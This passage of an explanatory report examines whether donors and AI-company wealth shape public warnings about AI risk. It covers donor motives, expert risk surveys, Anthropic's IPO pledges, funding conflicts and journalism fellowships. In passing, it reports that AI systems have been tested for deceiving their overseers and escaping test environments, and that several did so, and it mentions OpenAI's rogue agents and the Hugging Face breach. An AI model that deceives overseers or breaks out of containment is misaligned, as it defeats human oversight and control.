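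The field was still small in 2014, the year Bostrom's book came out. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) lists seven groups working on global catastrophes in general, including MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, the two with budgets of $1.1 million. All such groups together had a few million dollars a year. AI safety received about a hundred times as much in 2025, $566 million.

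The dates are weaker evidence against the charge that donors spread the fear. The belief predates the money, but most warnings that reached a mass audience came in 2023 or later, after the gifts of 2021. Weiss-Blatt could therefore accept every date in the table and still argue that donors turned an obscure belief into a public issue.

### What persuaded the donors

Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, traces Jaan Tallinn's concern to his experience as an early investor in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought. Tallinn himself usually starts the story in 2009, a year before DeepMind existed, when he came across Yudkowsky's essays. He then met Yudkowsky and began giving to the institute, so on his account Yudkowsky had persuaded him before he gave any money. He later helped to found FLI and a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge University.

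Some of Tallinn's giving is hard to describe as paying for alarm about AI. Between 2018 and 2020 he gave cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 to Faculty AI, a London company, for work on bias, transparency and privacy. He told Kahn that making today's systems easier to understand might also make it safer to use AI smarter than people. But his investment company owned nearly 9% of Faculty, so he had a financial interest in its success.

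Musk had invested in DeepMind too, and Kahn reports that Bostrom's views influenced him. Musk publicly recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014 and gave FLI the $10 million five months later. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage with the book's central argument, which is that human bodies consist of useful atoms and that people depend on many other resources to survive. A machine using those resources for some other goal could therefore drive humanity to extinction without hating people.

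Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna relied on their staff, who took years to be persuaded of the danger from AI. Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, published a long essay in May 2012 explaining why he would not recommend donations to Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI. The 2014 review was "rather cursory", by its own description, and consisted mainly of conversations with two researchers who already worked on catastrophic risk. In 2016, after Open Philanthropy had made its first grants on AI, Karnofsky wrote that he had changed his mind about the danger. The foundation gave MIRI about $9.8 million in two grants in 2019 and 2020.

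Smith reports that Alexander Berger was a bit sceptical of the interest in AI when he arrived to work on global health more than a decade ago. Other philanthropists found that interest weird, which Berger considers a drawback that a foundation should be willing to accept. The couple funding the work could have won admiration more easily by giving to other causes in 2015, which is some evidence that they and their staff were sincerely worried about AI. Berger also says that the early grants now look prescient, but he runs the foundation that made them.

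Less is known about Vitalik Buterin's reasons. His fullest explanation, the essay *My techno-optimism*, came out in 2023, two years after his gift to FLI, and cites a survey of AI researchers. The size of that gift is weak evidence of how worried he was, because most of it was a joke cryptocurrency that its creators had sent him unasked, and its price had soared. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives his estimate of the chance of doom as 10%. Sam Bankman-Fried adopted effective altruism as a student, before he had a fortune to give away.

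These histories support the view that belief came first, but they are not independent. Tallinn had read Yudkowsky, Musk had read Bostrom, and one of the two people Open Philanthropy consulted worked at Bostrom's institute. Several rich people who were convinced by the same few writers provide less evidence than several who reached the conclusion separately.

### What researchers and forecasters think

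If only people with grants believed in the danger, surveys of other AI researchers should find almost no concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these surveys, which AI Impacts ran in late 2023 with 2,778 respondents who had all published at leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round held in May and June 2026. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the overall medians from that round. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers an older project that brought together people who strongly disagreed.

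There are also two small polls from the autumn of 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports one by the website Cybernews, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports one by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet.

| Who answered | When | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,321 of the researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Will AI cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
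| AI experts | May–June 2026 | Will AI kill more than 10% of people within five years? | median 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| Superforecasters | May–June 2026 | the same | median 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050, 2.4% by 2100 |
| 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | Could self-improving AI be a major risk to humanity within five years? | 30.4% very plausible, 33.3% somewhat, 7.8% not at all |
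| 50 Nordic researchers and other experts | November 2026 | Will AI cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050? | from low to 60–80%, and some would not guess |
| 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters | April–May 2023 | Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | 0.12% |
| 11 people concerned about AI | April–May 2023 | the same | 20% |

The 2023 survey used four wordings to ask about extinction or something like it. Three produced a median of 5% and one produced 10%. Aaron Scher of MIRI cited only the higher figure in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), describing a median view of "something like a 10% chance". Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, also gives a median of 10%, which he attributes to a more recent survey from December 2024. But AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey that month, so his figure probably comes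 from the same data.

Sceptics suspect that worried researchers were keener to answer the survey. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that about 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people surely weren't defending a career in AI safety, but they had thought so little about the question that their 5% may mean only that they considered the outcome unlikely and weren't sure.

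The questions may also have suggested the answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who fear extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace sees little incentive to please funders such as Coefficient, because money for this kind of work has been easy to find and much of it goes to respondents, who get $50 each. That answers the charge that she bent the results, but it also means donors were happy to pay for surveys that asked thousands of people about extinction.

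The Forecasting Research Institute, which Coefficient has also funded, asks a more precise question and gets less alarming answers. Its experts give a 5% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and they presumably think extinction is less likely, since such a disaster would leave most people alive. They would raise the 5% to 10% if AI could match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and lower it to 2% if AI were still only a capable assistant by then. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the median member of the public gave 35%. If campaigners have frightened people about AI, they haven't made the public expect this kind of disaster more than experts do.

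Well-known researchers differ even more than the surveys do. According to Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, puts the chance below 0.01%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to all such figures, low or high, because no validated method produces them.

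The figures are still useful as a record of what people believe. Many researchers with no income from AI safety put the chance of catastrophe at several per cent, which is hard to explain if the concern exists only because donors pay for it. But the surveys give much less support to the claim that doom is likely. Very few of the researchers and forecasters surveyed would agree with Nate Soares, who told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that the death of everyone is "the most likely outcome".

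### Whether donors chose who was heard

A donor can change what the public hears without paying anyone to lie. If many people held sincere views about AI, and donors gave salaries, offices and publicity only to the most worried, every funded messenger would be honest, but the public would still get a distorted picture of what informed people think. This selection effect is the best reply to evidence that the messengers are sincere.

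The 2023 survey suggests how easily funding could determine which sincere experts the public hears from. On the lowest count, 38% of respondents, or more than 1,000 people, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. That is enough people to staff every group that warns the public many times over. In the figures Hanania quotes, a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less, which would be nearly 700 people. A rich donor who wanted to reassure the public could have filled as many organisations with equally sincere experts.

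Before Open Philanthropy made any grants on AI, it knew that people who think existential risks are large are more likely to write about them. Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute pointed this out in a 2013 conversation, and Open Philanthropy's 2014 review includes the notes. Donors can strengthen that tendency by paying the writers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from AI safety and related fields gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, five times the researchers' median in 2023. Audiences select themselves in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median before a talk at Harvard was about 50%.

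Berger's own account shows how much donors' choices matter. Coefficient, a donor worried about AI, helped to start Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the Hugging Face breach. Berger told Smith that such groups "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". The breach did more than any essay to raise concern about AI in 2026. OpenAI had already disclosed it, so Coefficient did not create the news, but it helped to determine who would explain it.

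Defenders reply that the early messengers persisted when there was little money. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, spent most of a decade warning about AI before Musk's gift to FLI, on a budget that would not pay for one of today's larger research teams. He would probably have carried on without the later donors, but it is unclear how many people would have listened. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Lifeboat Foundation were also on Open Philanthropy's list in 2014, and both are far less prominent today than MIRI. Donors may have caused that difference, or they may have backed the writers who were already more persuasive.

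The other reply is that anyone can check the arguments, whoever paid for them. This works well for the early steps, because researchers can test whether AI systems deceive their overseers or break out of a test environment, and several systems have done so. The last step, from a system escaping control to everyone dying, is much harder to check. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof, or they come to resemble religious ones. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks an AI system that tried to make a deadly virus would probably fail at the practical work of assembling it. Checking also takes time, and donors fund much more of this work by worried people than by sceptics.

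Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger disasters from smaller ones, which people can observe. The institute's forecasts show how slowly such a test would work. The median expert thought that if a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage happened by 2050, there was an even chance of it happening by 2035. Someone who agreed, and who put the chance of such a disaster by 2050 at 62%, would give it a 31% chance by 2035. If 2035 passed without one, that person should lower their estimate for 2050 only to about 45%.

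## The view that AI wealth softens the warnings

While donors who fear AI may give the most frightened people a louder voice, donors who own shares in AI companies could soften the warnings. They might give generously to AI safety but choose groups whose work lets the companies carry on. Groups that want a halt would then be short of money, and the public would hear a milder warning. This argument is hard to reconcile with some critics' claim that loud warnings help the companies, because if they did, these donors would have no financial reason to avoid the loudest groups.

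The question became pressing in November 2026, when Anthropic's Nasdaq listing brought its founders and staff much closer to having money they could give away.

### How much AI wealth could go to charity

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reports that Amodei presented the pledge in January as a response to inequality, so it was not a promise to fund AI safety. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledge at about $38 billion. At the November listing price, it was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that Anthropic's listing documents describe the pledges as non-binding and that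 the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

About half of Anthropic's staff have also pledged shares. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each pledged by a newer employee. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff had pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in another $53 billion from the company. That is about 2.3 company shares for each employee share, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares must belong to longer-serving employees. Many of them joined when Anthropic was a small breakaway from OpenAI, and they presumably care more about AI safety than most people in the industry.

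The company itself has put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% from a baseline, reportedly the listing price of $83 a share. The first such rise would take the shares to about $124.50. The table scales the published estimates to two share prices and gives the results in billions of dollars.

| Source of giving | At $83, the listing price | At $126, the close on 4 December |
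| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' pledge | 112 | 170 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 70 | 107 |
| Shares pledged by staff | 20 | 31 |
| Company's match for staff | 46 | 70 |
| Sum | about 250 | about 380 |

The other large source is the OpenAI Foundation. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (May 2026), Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, put the foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion. Much of the later discussion starts from her numbers. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, she estimated that the foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff together had $370 billion to give, or about $37 billion a year if they paid out 10% annually. The whole AI safety field received about $566 million in 2025, which is about 1.5% of that annual figure.

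If share values fell by a third, the $370 billion would shrink to $247 billion and the annual sum to about $25 billion. The payout rate could make a much bigger difference. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich says that rich people in earlier waves of philanthropy gave away about 1% to 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, Ransohoff's $370 billion would yield $5.6 billion a year, and the reduced sum $3.7 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is so far closer to Reich's rate than to Ransohoff's, since it plans to give $1 billion in 2026, less than 0.5% of its stake. Reich accepts that this generation may give faster, because people who expect AI to remake the world within ten years have little reason to wait.

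### Share prices and listings

A fall of a third is plausible, because Anthropic's shares fell that much in their first week. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and dropped to $73.85 on the 25th. By 4 December they had closed at $126, about 70% above the low, according to the German article *Anthropic Aktie* (2026).

Other AI shares fell in the autumn. The Nasdaq, which includes many technology companies, lost more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's listing, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) reports that on 4 December the chipmakers Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD each fell about 8% while Anthropic gained 4%. An index of AI shares is therefore a poor guide to the money available for giving, which depends on how two companies perform.

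Only one of the two has listed. In September, Smith still described both listings as planned for 2026, but that month Altman ruled out a listing for OpenAI before 2027. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi later put the chance of OpenAI announcing a listing by June 2027 at 28%, according to Teleborsa's *OpenAI, IPO potrebbe slittare a fine 2027* (2026). Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* confirms that OpenAI was still private in December. That autumn, OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion in a private funding round, which would make a 26% stake worth $325 billion. *Finanzierungsprobleme werfen Fragen zum OpenAI-IPO auf* reports that investors hesitated even after OpenAI had lowered the price, so the stake may be worth less.

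Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for most of theirs. But the founders did sell more than 23 million shares in the listing, for about $1.9 billion. If they gave away 80% of that, ignoring tax, charities would receive $1.5 billion, nearly three times what AI safety received in 2025.

TNW concludes from these numbers that if AI shares pay for the groups that check on AI companies, a crash would cut those groups' budgets just when the case for scrutiny had become stronger. That would be true if the crash followed a serious accident, but if shares fell because AI had stopped improving, the need for scrutiny might shrink too. The groups' dependence on AI shares is also mostly in the future, because most of Coefficient's giving still comes from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune.

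### How donors could favor milder groups without planning to

AI wealth could soften the warnings without anyone organising it. Someone who thinks no company should build frontier AI is unlikely to take a job at Anthropic, so hiring removes most supporters of a halt from the pool of potential donors. Employees work with colleagues who mostly believe that a careful company should stay at the front, and they know many of the people they might fund. According to Transformer, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined.

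Busy donors then turn to advisers. Coefficient invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to put money into its funds, and Longview and the Astralis Foundation offer similar services. Suppose 100 employees each have $1 million to give, and 80 would rather fund safety testing while 20 prefer a campaign for a halt. The campaign gets $20 million if they all give directly, but nothing if they all use one adviser who funds whatever most of them prefer. This happens without any donor changing their mind or anyone telling the adviser to avoid the campaign.

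How often this happens depends on how many donors defer to the same advice. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Asterisk he expected some deference to organisations like his, but well under 50%. About half the money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which makes its own decisions, and he thinks many other donors will not listen to Coefficient at all. Reich hopes many donors will use such organisations. He finds that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but he thinks they can usually manage only two of the three unless they hand the money to an organisation like Coefficient.

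Planning to donate shares can also create a conflict of interest. When Anthropic's shares fell from about $95 to $87.64 in November, its charitable commitments lost about $12 billion in value. An employee who plans to donate shares to pay for malaria nets therefore has an unselfish reason to want the company to prosper, and to hesitate before funding a campaign to stop its work. The founders also stand to gain personally, since the 20% they would keep was worth about $4 billion each at the listing price.

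Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has acknowledged part of the problem. He formerly headed Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. He led the latest revision of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. Under the February 2026 revision, Anthropic recommends that leading AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and those bodies must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky later said that many Anthropic employees mix socially with the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer with no shares in Anthropic could therefore still depend on donations from people who own them.

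In the same post, Karnofsky argued for getting companies to do more "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". Companies are more likely to adopt such measures, and a donor could sensibly prefer them for that reason alone. An employee with valuable shares would also be most comfortable funding them. Transformer expects the money to favor groups that test models, research alignment or draft workable rules, with little going to PauseAI and MIRI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

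AI wealth has paid for some campaigning that could restrict AI companies. By March 2026, Anthropic's employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, at least two of whom support AI safety regulation. The company has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. But a shareholder can support regulation and expect Anthropic to thrive under it, whereas a halt to AI development would threaten the value of their shares.

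### The accusation against Coefficient Giving

Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient's personal ties to Anthropic, including Karnofsky, give her some grounds for suspicion. Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Smith calls Coefficient a favorite of Anthropic's executives.

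When Smith brought up the impression that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He said Coefficient did not have the same personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation. A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna told the *New York Times* that in 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, which they have not named, to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL. If Anthropic's shares fell, the couple would lose no personal wealth from that stake, but the nonprofit would have less to give.

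Coefficient had no need to please anyone at Anthropic when Moskovitz and Tuna supplied nearly all its money. It now seeks other large donors, and Anthropic's staff are among the most promising. A grant to a group that protests against their employer might put them off donating, so Coefficient has a stronger reason to be cautious about such grants in 2027 than it had when it first turned PauseAI away.

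None of this establishes why Coefficient turned PauseAI away. Its staff may believe that protests achieve little, or that a halt is unrealistic or undesirable, opinions also held by people with no connection to Anthropic. In October 2025 Coefficient published an appeal for more funders of AI safety, in which it admitted that its concentrated share of the money was a problem and asked others to correct its blind spots. Elmore's complaint also reached a wide audience through Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient.

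### Rules on accepting AI money

Groups can protect themselves by refusing some donations. The table shows the positions that Transformer reported in March 2026.

| Organisation | What it does | Position on money from AI companies and their staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | tests advanced models | takes none from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
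| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | publishes Transformer | takes none from frontier AI companies or their employees |
| Epoch AI | studies AI progress | accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety | research and public statements | no published policy on gifts from these companies' employees |
| FAR AI | safety research | no published policy on gifts from these companies' employees |
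| MIRI | research and public warnings | no published policy on gifts from these companies' employees |

METR has the most at stake because it may have to embarrass the companies it tests, so it can't depend on their money. Two of its researchers spent six days at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, investigating the Hugging Face breach. METR's stated rule allows gifts from ordinary employees who have no dealings with it, but METR told Transformer that in practice it is much stricter and has turned donations down to be, and be seen as, impartial.

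Tarbell's policy is the only one in the table that rules out donations from all employees. As Transformer quotes it, the policy covers corporate contributions and personal donations but does not mention money that arrives through a fund. Tarbell takes money from Coefficient and Longview, both of which offer to manage donations for rich people in AI. It could therefore refuse a check from an Anthropic engineer and later receive a grant from a fund that the engineer had paid into. To prevent this, Tarbell would have to ask its funders where the money for each grant came from, and some donors give anonymously.

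A group without a policy on AI money may never have taken any, and may be unwilling to bend its conclusions to get it. MIRI, for example, would find it hard to please Anthropic's shareholders without abandoning its central message. The lack of a policy matters more for a research group whose findings could help or hurt a particular company, because readers can't tell which gifts it would refuse. The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that recipients of AI money could come to look like "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders", whatever their research found.

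Strict rules can also put the groups that adopt them at a disadvantage. If METR refuses the fastest-growing source of money and a less careful rival accepts it, the rival can hire more people and publish more tests. A policy protects the independence of the group that adopts it, but can't stop AI wealth from determining which groups grow. Other donors would have to make up the difference, and the obvious candidate is Coefficient, the funder that Elmore accuses, so the problem would remain.

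### What groups calling for a halt have received

Known grants show that money tied to AI does reach groups that want AI development halted or paused, contrary to the claim that it never does. MIRI wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, yet most of the $16.3 million it raised in the winter of 2025–26 came from Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Tallinn, another early Anthropic investor, funded MIRI's SFF match. FLI, which called for a six-month pause in 2023, relies mainly on cryptocurrency from Buterin and does not need AI shares.

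The weaker claim, that these groups receive less, fits the record well. Coefficient gave Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025, more than double MIRI's winter total, and later gave Resolution almost ten times MIRI's total. SFF's recommendations for 2025 included neither ControlAI nor PauseAI. According to Weiss-Blatt, Stop AI has no wealthy backer. Full accounts for 2026 will not appear until well into 2027, and they may include gifts that change this comparison.

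Research groups would receive more even if donors had no shares to protect, because these groups have to pay for computing power and compete with AI companies for staff, while a protest group can rely on volunteers. Tax law also favors research. Many Anthropic employees will keep their pledged shares in accounts called donor-advised funds, which can generally give only to charities, and US law limits how much a charity can lobby. Someone who has already put shares into such a fund can easily support MIRI's research but would struggle to pay for a lobbying campaign.

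Some of the disagreement also predates the wealth. In 2012, nine years before Anthropic was founded, Karnofsky publicly argued against donating to MIRI. Open Philanthropy later funded MIRI until just before Anthropic's founding. A critic could attribute the lack of new grants after that to Anthropic's influence, but MIRI was not running fundraisers in those years, so the lack of grants is weak evidence for this.

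SFF's 2025 round offers a small test of whether a donor's investments determine which groups get funded, because several panels advised on Tallinn's money. The freedom panel recommended 34 times as much for MIRI as the main panel did. Two MIRI leaders sat on the main panel, which may account for some of the gap, but Tallinn's shares were the same in both cases and can't explain it. The choice of evaluators affected MIRI's recommendation far more than Tallinn's investments could have. If Anthropic's staff rely on advisers who share their outlook, those advisers may affect their giving more than the staff's wish to protect their shares does.

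These grants come almost entirely from people who were rich before the AI boom, so they are weak evidence of how Anthropic's employees will give. Better evidence should be available after spring 2027, when most of those employees can sell their shares. Researchers could then compare their donations with those of people who rate the danger equally high but own no AI shares. If the shareholders gave a clearly smaller proportion of their money to organizations that want a halt, even after accounting for differences in the two groups' views on a halt, financial interest would be a likely reason.

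## Whether funders shape what is said

Donors who fear AI and donors who own shares in AI companies can influence public warnings in the same ways. They can fund people who already say what they like, without changing what those people say. They can also attach terms to the money, which can alter what a recipient says. The same can happen without any terms, because applicants may guess what a donor wants and offer it unasked, and someone whose grant runs out after a year has a reason to please whoever decides on the next one.

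### Who gets the money

The Frame Fellowship, which Akshyae Singh started with Austin Chen of Manifund, trains video makers and other online creators to talk about AI. Singh (2026) reports in *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety* that they chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants for the first cohort, which met in San Francisco from January to March 2026. Most of the 11 were new to the vocabulary of AI safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, so the organisers were not choosing only committed believers. When they chose the 14 fellows in the second cohort, they considered "past AI safety engagement" among other things, according to *Meet the Fellows*.

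The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, also pays reporters to work in other newsrooms. According to its *Fellowship* page, fellows train for three months and then spend nine at an outlet such as CBS News or *Time*, on salaries of $75,000 to $135,000. Tarbell tests and interviews applicants before any newsroom meets them, so editors choose from a list Tarbell has narrowed.

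The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* quotes Tarbell as saying it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But an earlier call, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, described the ideal applicant as someone "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence" and recommended journalism as a way to "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". A good reporter who expects AI to be an ordinary technology could meet the stated standard and still conclude from the call that Tarbell wanted someone else.

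Tarbell's critics focus on this kind of choice. The Dossier calls the centre a "funding pipeline" and calculates from the centre's public accounts that it pays an average of more than $7,600 for each article it supports. That figure is plausible, since *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) reports that grants in the summer of 2026 ranged from $1,000 to $20,000. It is a lot for a single article, but the grants can cover any reporting cost, including months of a journalist's time, so the average is weak evidence of how much anyone profits.

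The Dossier's better argument is that whoever picks the pitches has no need to edit the copy. A panel scores the applications, and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. The Dossier also concedes that nobody has found a memo giving orders to the reporters.

### Fellows in Congress

Politico made the same argument about Washington in October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government and pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had in effect created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. By the time of the article, more than a dozen AI fellows worked in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Each of the three senators closest to the majority leader, Chuck Schumer,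 on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to have a licence to build advanced AI.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or steer fellows to particular offices. But Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. The language about shared interests later disappeared from Horizon's website.

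Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. That rule would have prevented most of Horizon's AI placements. It would also apply to fellows funded by companies. Two months later, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology firms were helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, one of the programmes that Zwetsloot had named as comparable to his own.

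Horizon continued to place fellows after the article, and Congress has not passed Blumenthal's licensing plan. The lack of a law is weak evidence that the fellows had little influence, since Congress passes few technology laws and a fellow may affect a bill that fails. The coverage seems to have affected Open Philanthropy more. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that Politico's stories bothered the foundation, which by late 2025 had changed its name and hired more political communications staff.

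### What the terms say

Most of the calls for proposals fix a subject and leave the conclusion open, at least on paper.

| Programme | What the funder asks for | What it leaves to the recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frame Fellowship, first cohort | 60% of output over eight weeks on AI's effects on society | the other 40%, and which effects to cover |
| FLI's grants to creators | disclosure of FLI's support, with priority for three topics | platform, format and wording |
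| FLI's grants to religious groups | "moral principles in the form of red lines that must not be crossed" | where to draw the lines |
| Tarbell's reporting grants | a story on one of six subjects, such as AI policy or China | the reporting and its conclusions |
| Tarbell's grants to newsrooms | work in priority areas, such as lobbying and AI incidents | all editorial decisions |

Fellows could meet Frame's 60% rule with videos about workplace automation, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, mainly posts about AI and jobs. The rule, as the Inquirer describes it, did not even forbid a fellow from spending the 60% arguing that fears of extinction are silly, though that would have been awkward in a programme whose mentors included Robert Miles and the host of *Doom Debates*.

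The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is more open about its opinions. It introduces its programme for creators by accusing AI companies of "recklessly racing" towards systems they cannot control. In September 2026 it gave priority to content about the industry's "race-to-replace", about harms and incidents, and about how people might lose control of advanced AI. A video explaining why loss of control is unlikely would fit none of these topics well. FLI is "especially eager" to support people who will keep discussing AI safety in their regular output, so it hopes to influence what they publish beyond the videos it pays for.

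The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered grants of $30,000 to $300,000, up to $1.5 million in all, in its *Request for Proposals on religious projects*. FLI says in *Traditional Religions on AI Futures* that it approached religious groups because their views are largely absent from strategic discussions of AI. Applicants had to propose red lines. FLI wrote that it was "up to each group to decide what their red lines are", but told them where to read its own position on AI "to assess alignment". It also gave examples, including a letter from evangelical leaders to President Trump that opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

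The Dossier's *The Missionaries of AI Doom*, a hostile account, says FLI representatives distributed that letter to journalists in May 2025. If so, FLI promoted a religious statement and then presented it as a model to the next religious groups that sought its funding. The Dossier concludes that FLI pays faith communities to spread its agenda.

The winning projects only partly support that conclusion. FLI lists 16, from Orthodox scholars in eastern Europe to a Muslim initiative in Pakistan. None of the short summaries mentions extinction, though one project is meant to cover "existential questions" and another to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Three mention red lines or moral boundaries. The others focus more on human dignity, families, children and how to train clergy. Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, will teach pastors about the spiritual and psychological dangers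 of "social AI". Either the groups kept their own concerns, or FLI was willing to fund a wide range of worries about AI. The full proposals would be better evidence, because they run to eight pages and must include the red lines.

Funders with other views of AI also choose the subjects of the reporting they pay for. The Pulitzer Center gives journalists up to $25,000 each to investigate AI. Its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) calls for reporting on "real and current impact" while technology companies push "extinction narratives". The nine new fellows will look at data centres, surveillance and governments' use of AI. A reporter would do better to take an idea about AI systems escaping human control to Tarbell and one about surveillance in Malawi to the Pulitzer Center. If one of these funders has far more money than the other, readers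 will see more coverage of its subjects, even if every article is accurate.

Tarbell's list of subjects has widened. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave Tarbell a grant for reporting on "current & future harms from AI" (FLI, *Tarbell*, 2025). Tarbell used almost the same phrase in an appeal to donors (Tarbell Center, *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*), so FLI may have copied Tarbell's wording, or Tarbell may have chosen words that FLI would like. By October 2026, when Tarbell announced at least $10 million for newsrooms, its priorities included "AI's transformative potential" and explanatory reporting. The first grants were $250,000 to a reporting team at NPR, the American public radio network, and $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose (Roush, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, 2026).

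Frame's planned "Amplifier" track comes closest to paying creators for a conclusion. Singh announced in June 2026 that it would place fellows inside AI safety organisations to "amplify your messages". These fellows would be doing a press officer's work. That is not improper if viewers know, but they could easily mistake the employer's view for the creator's own.

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

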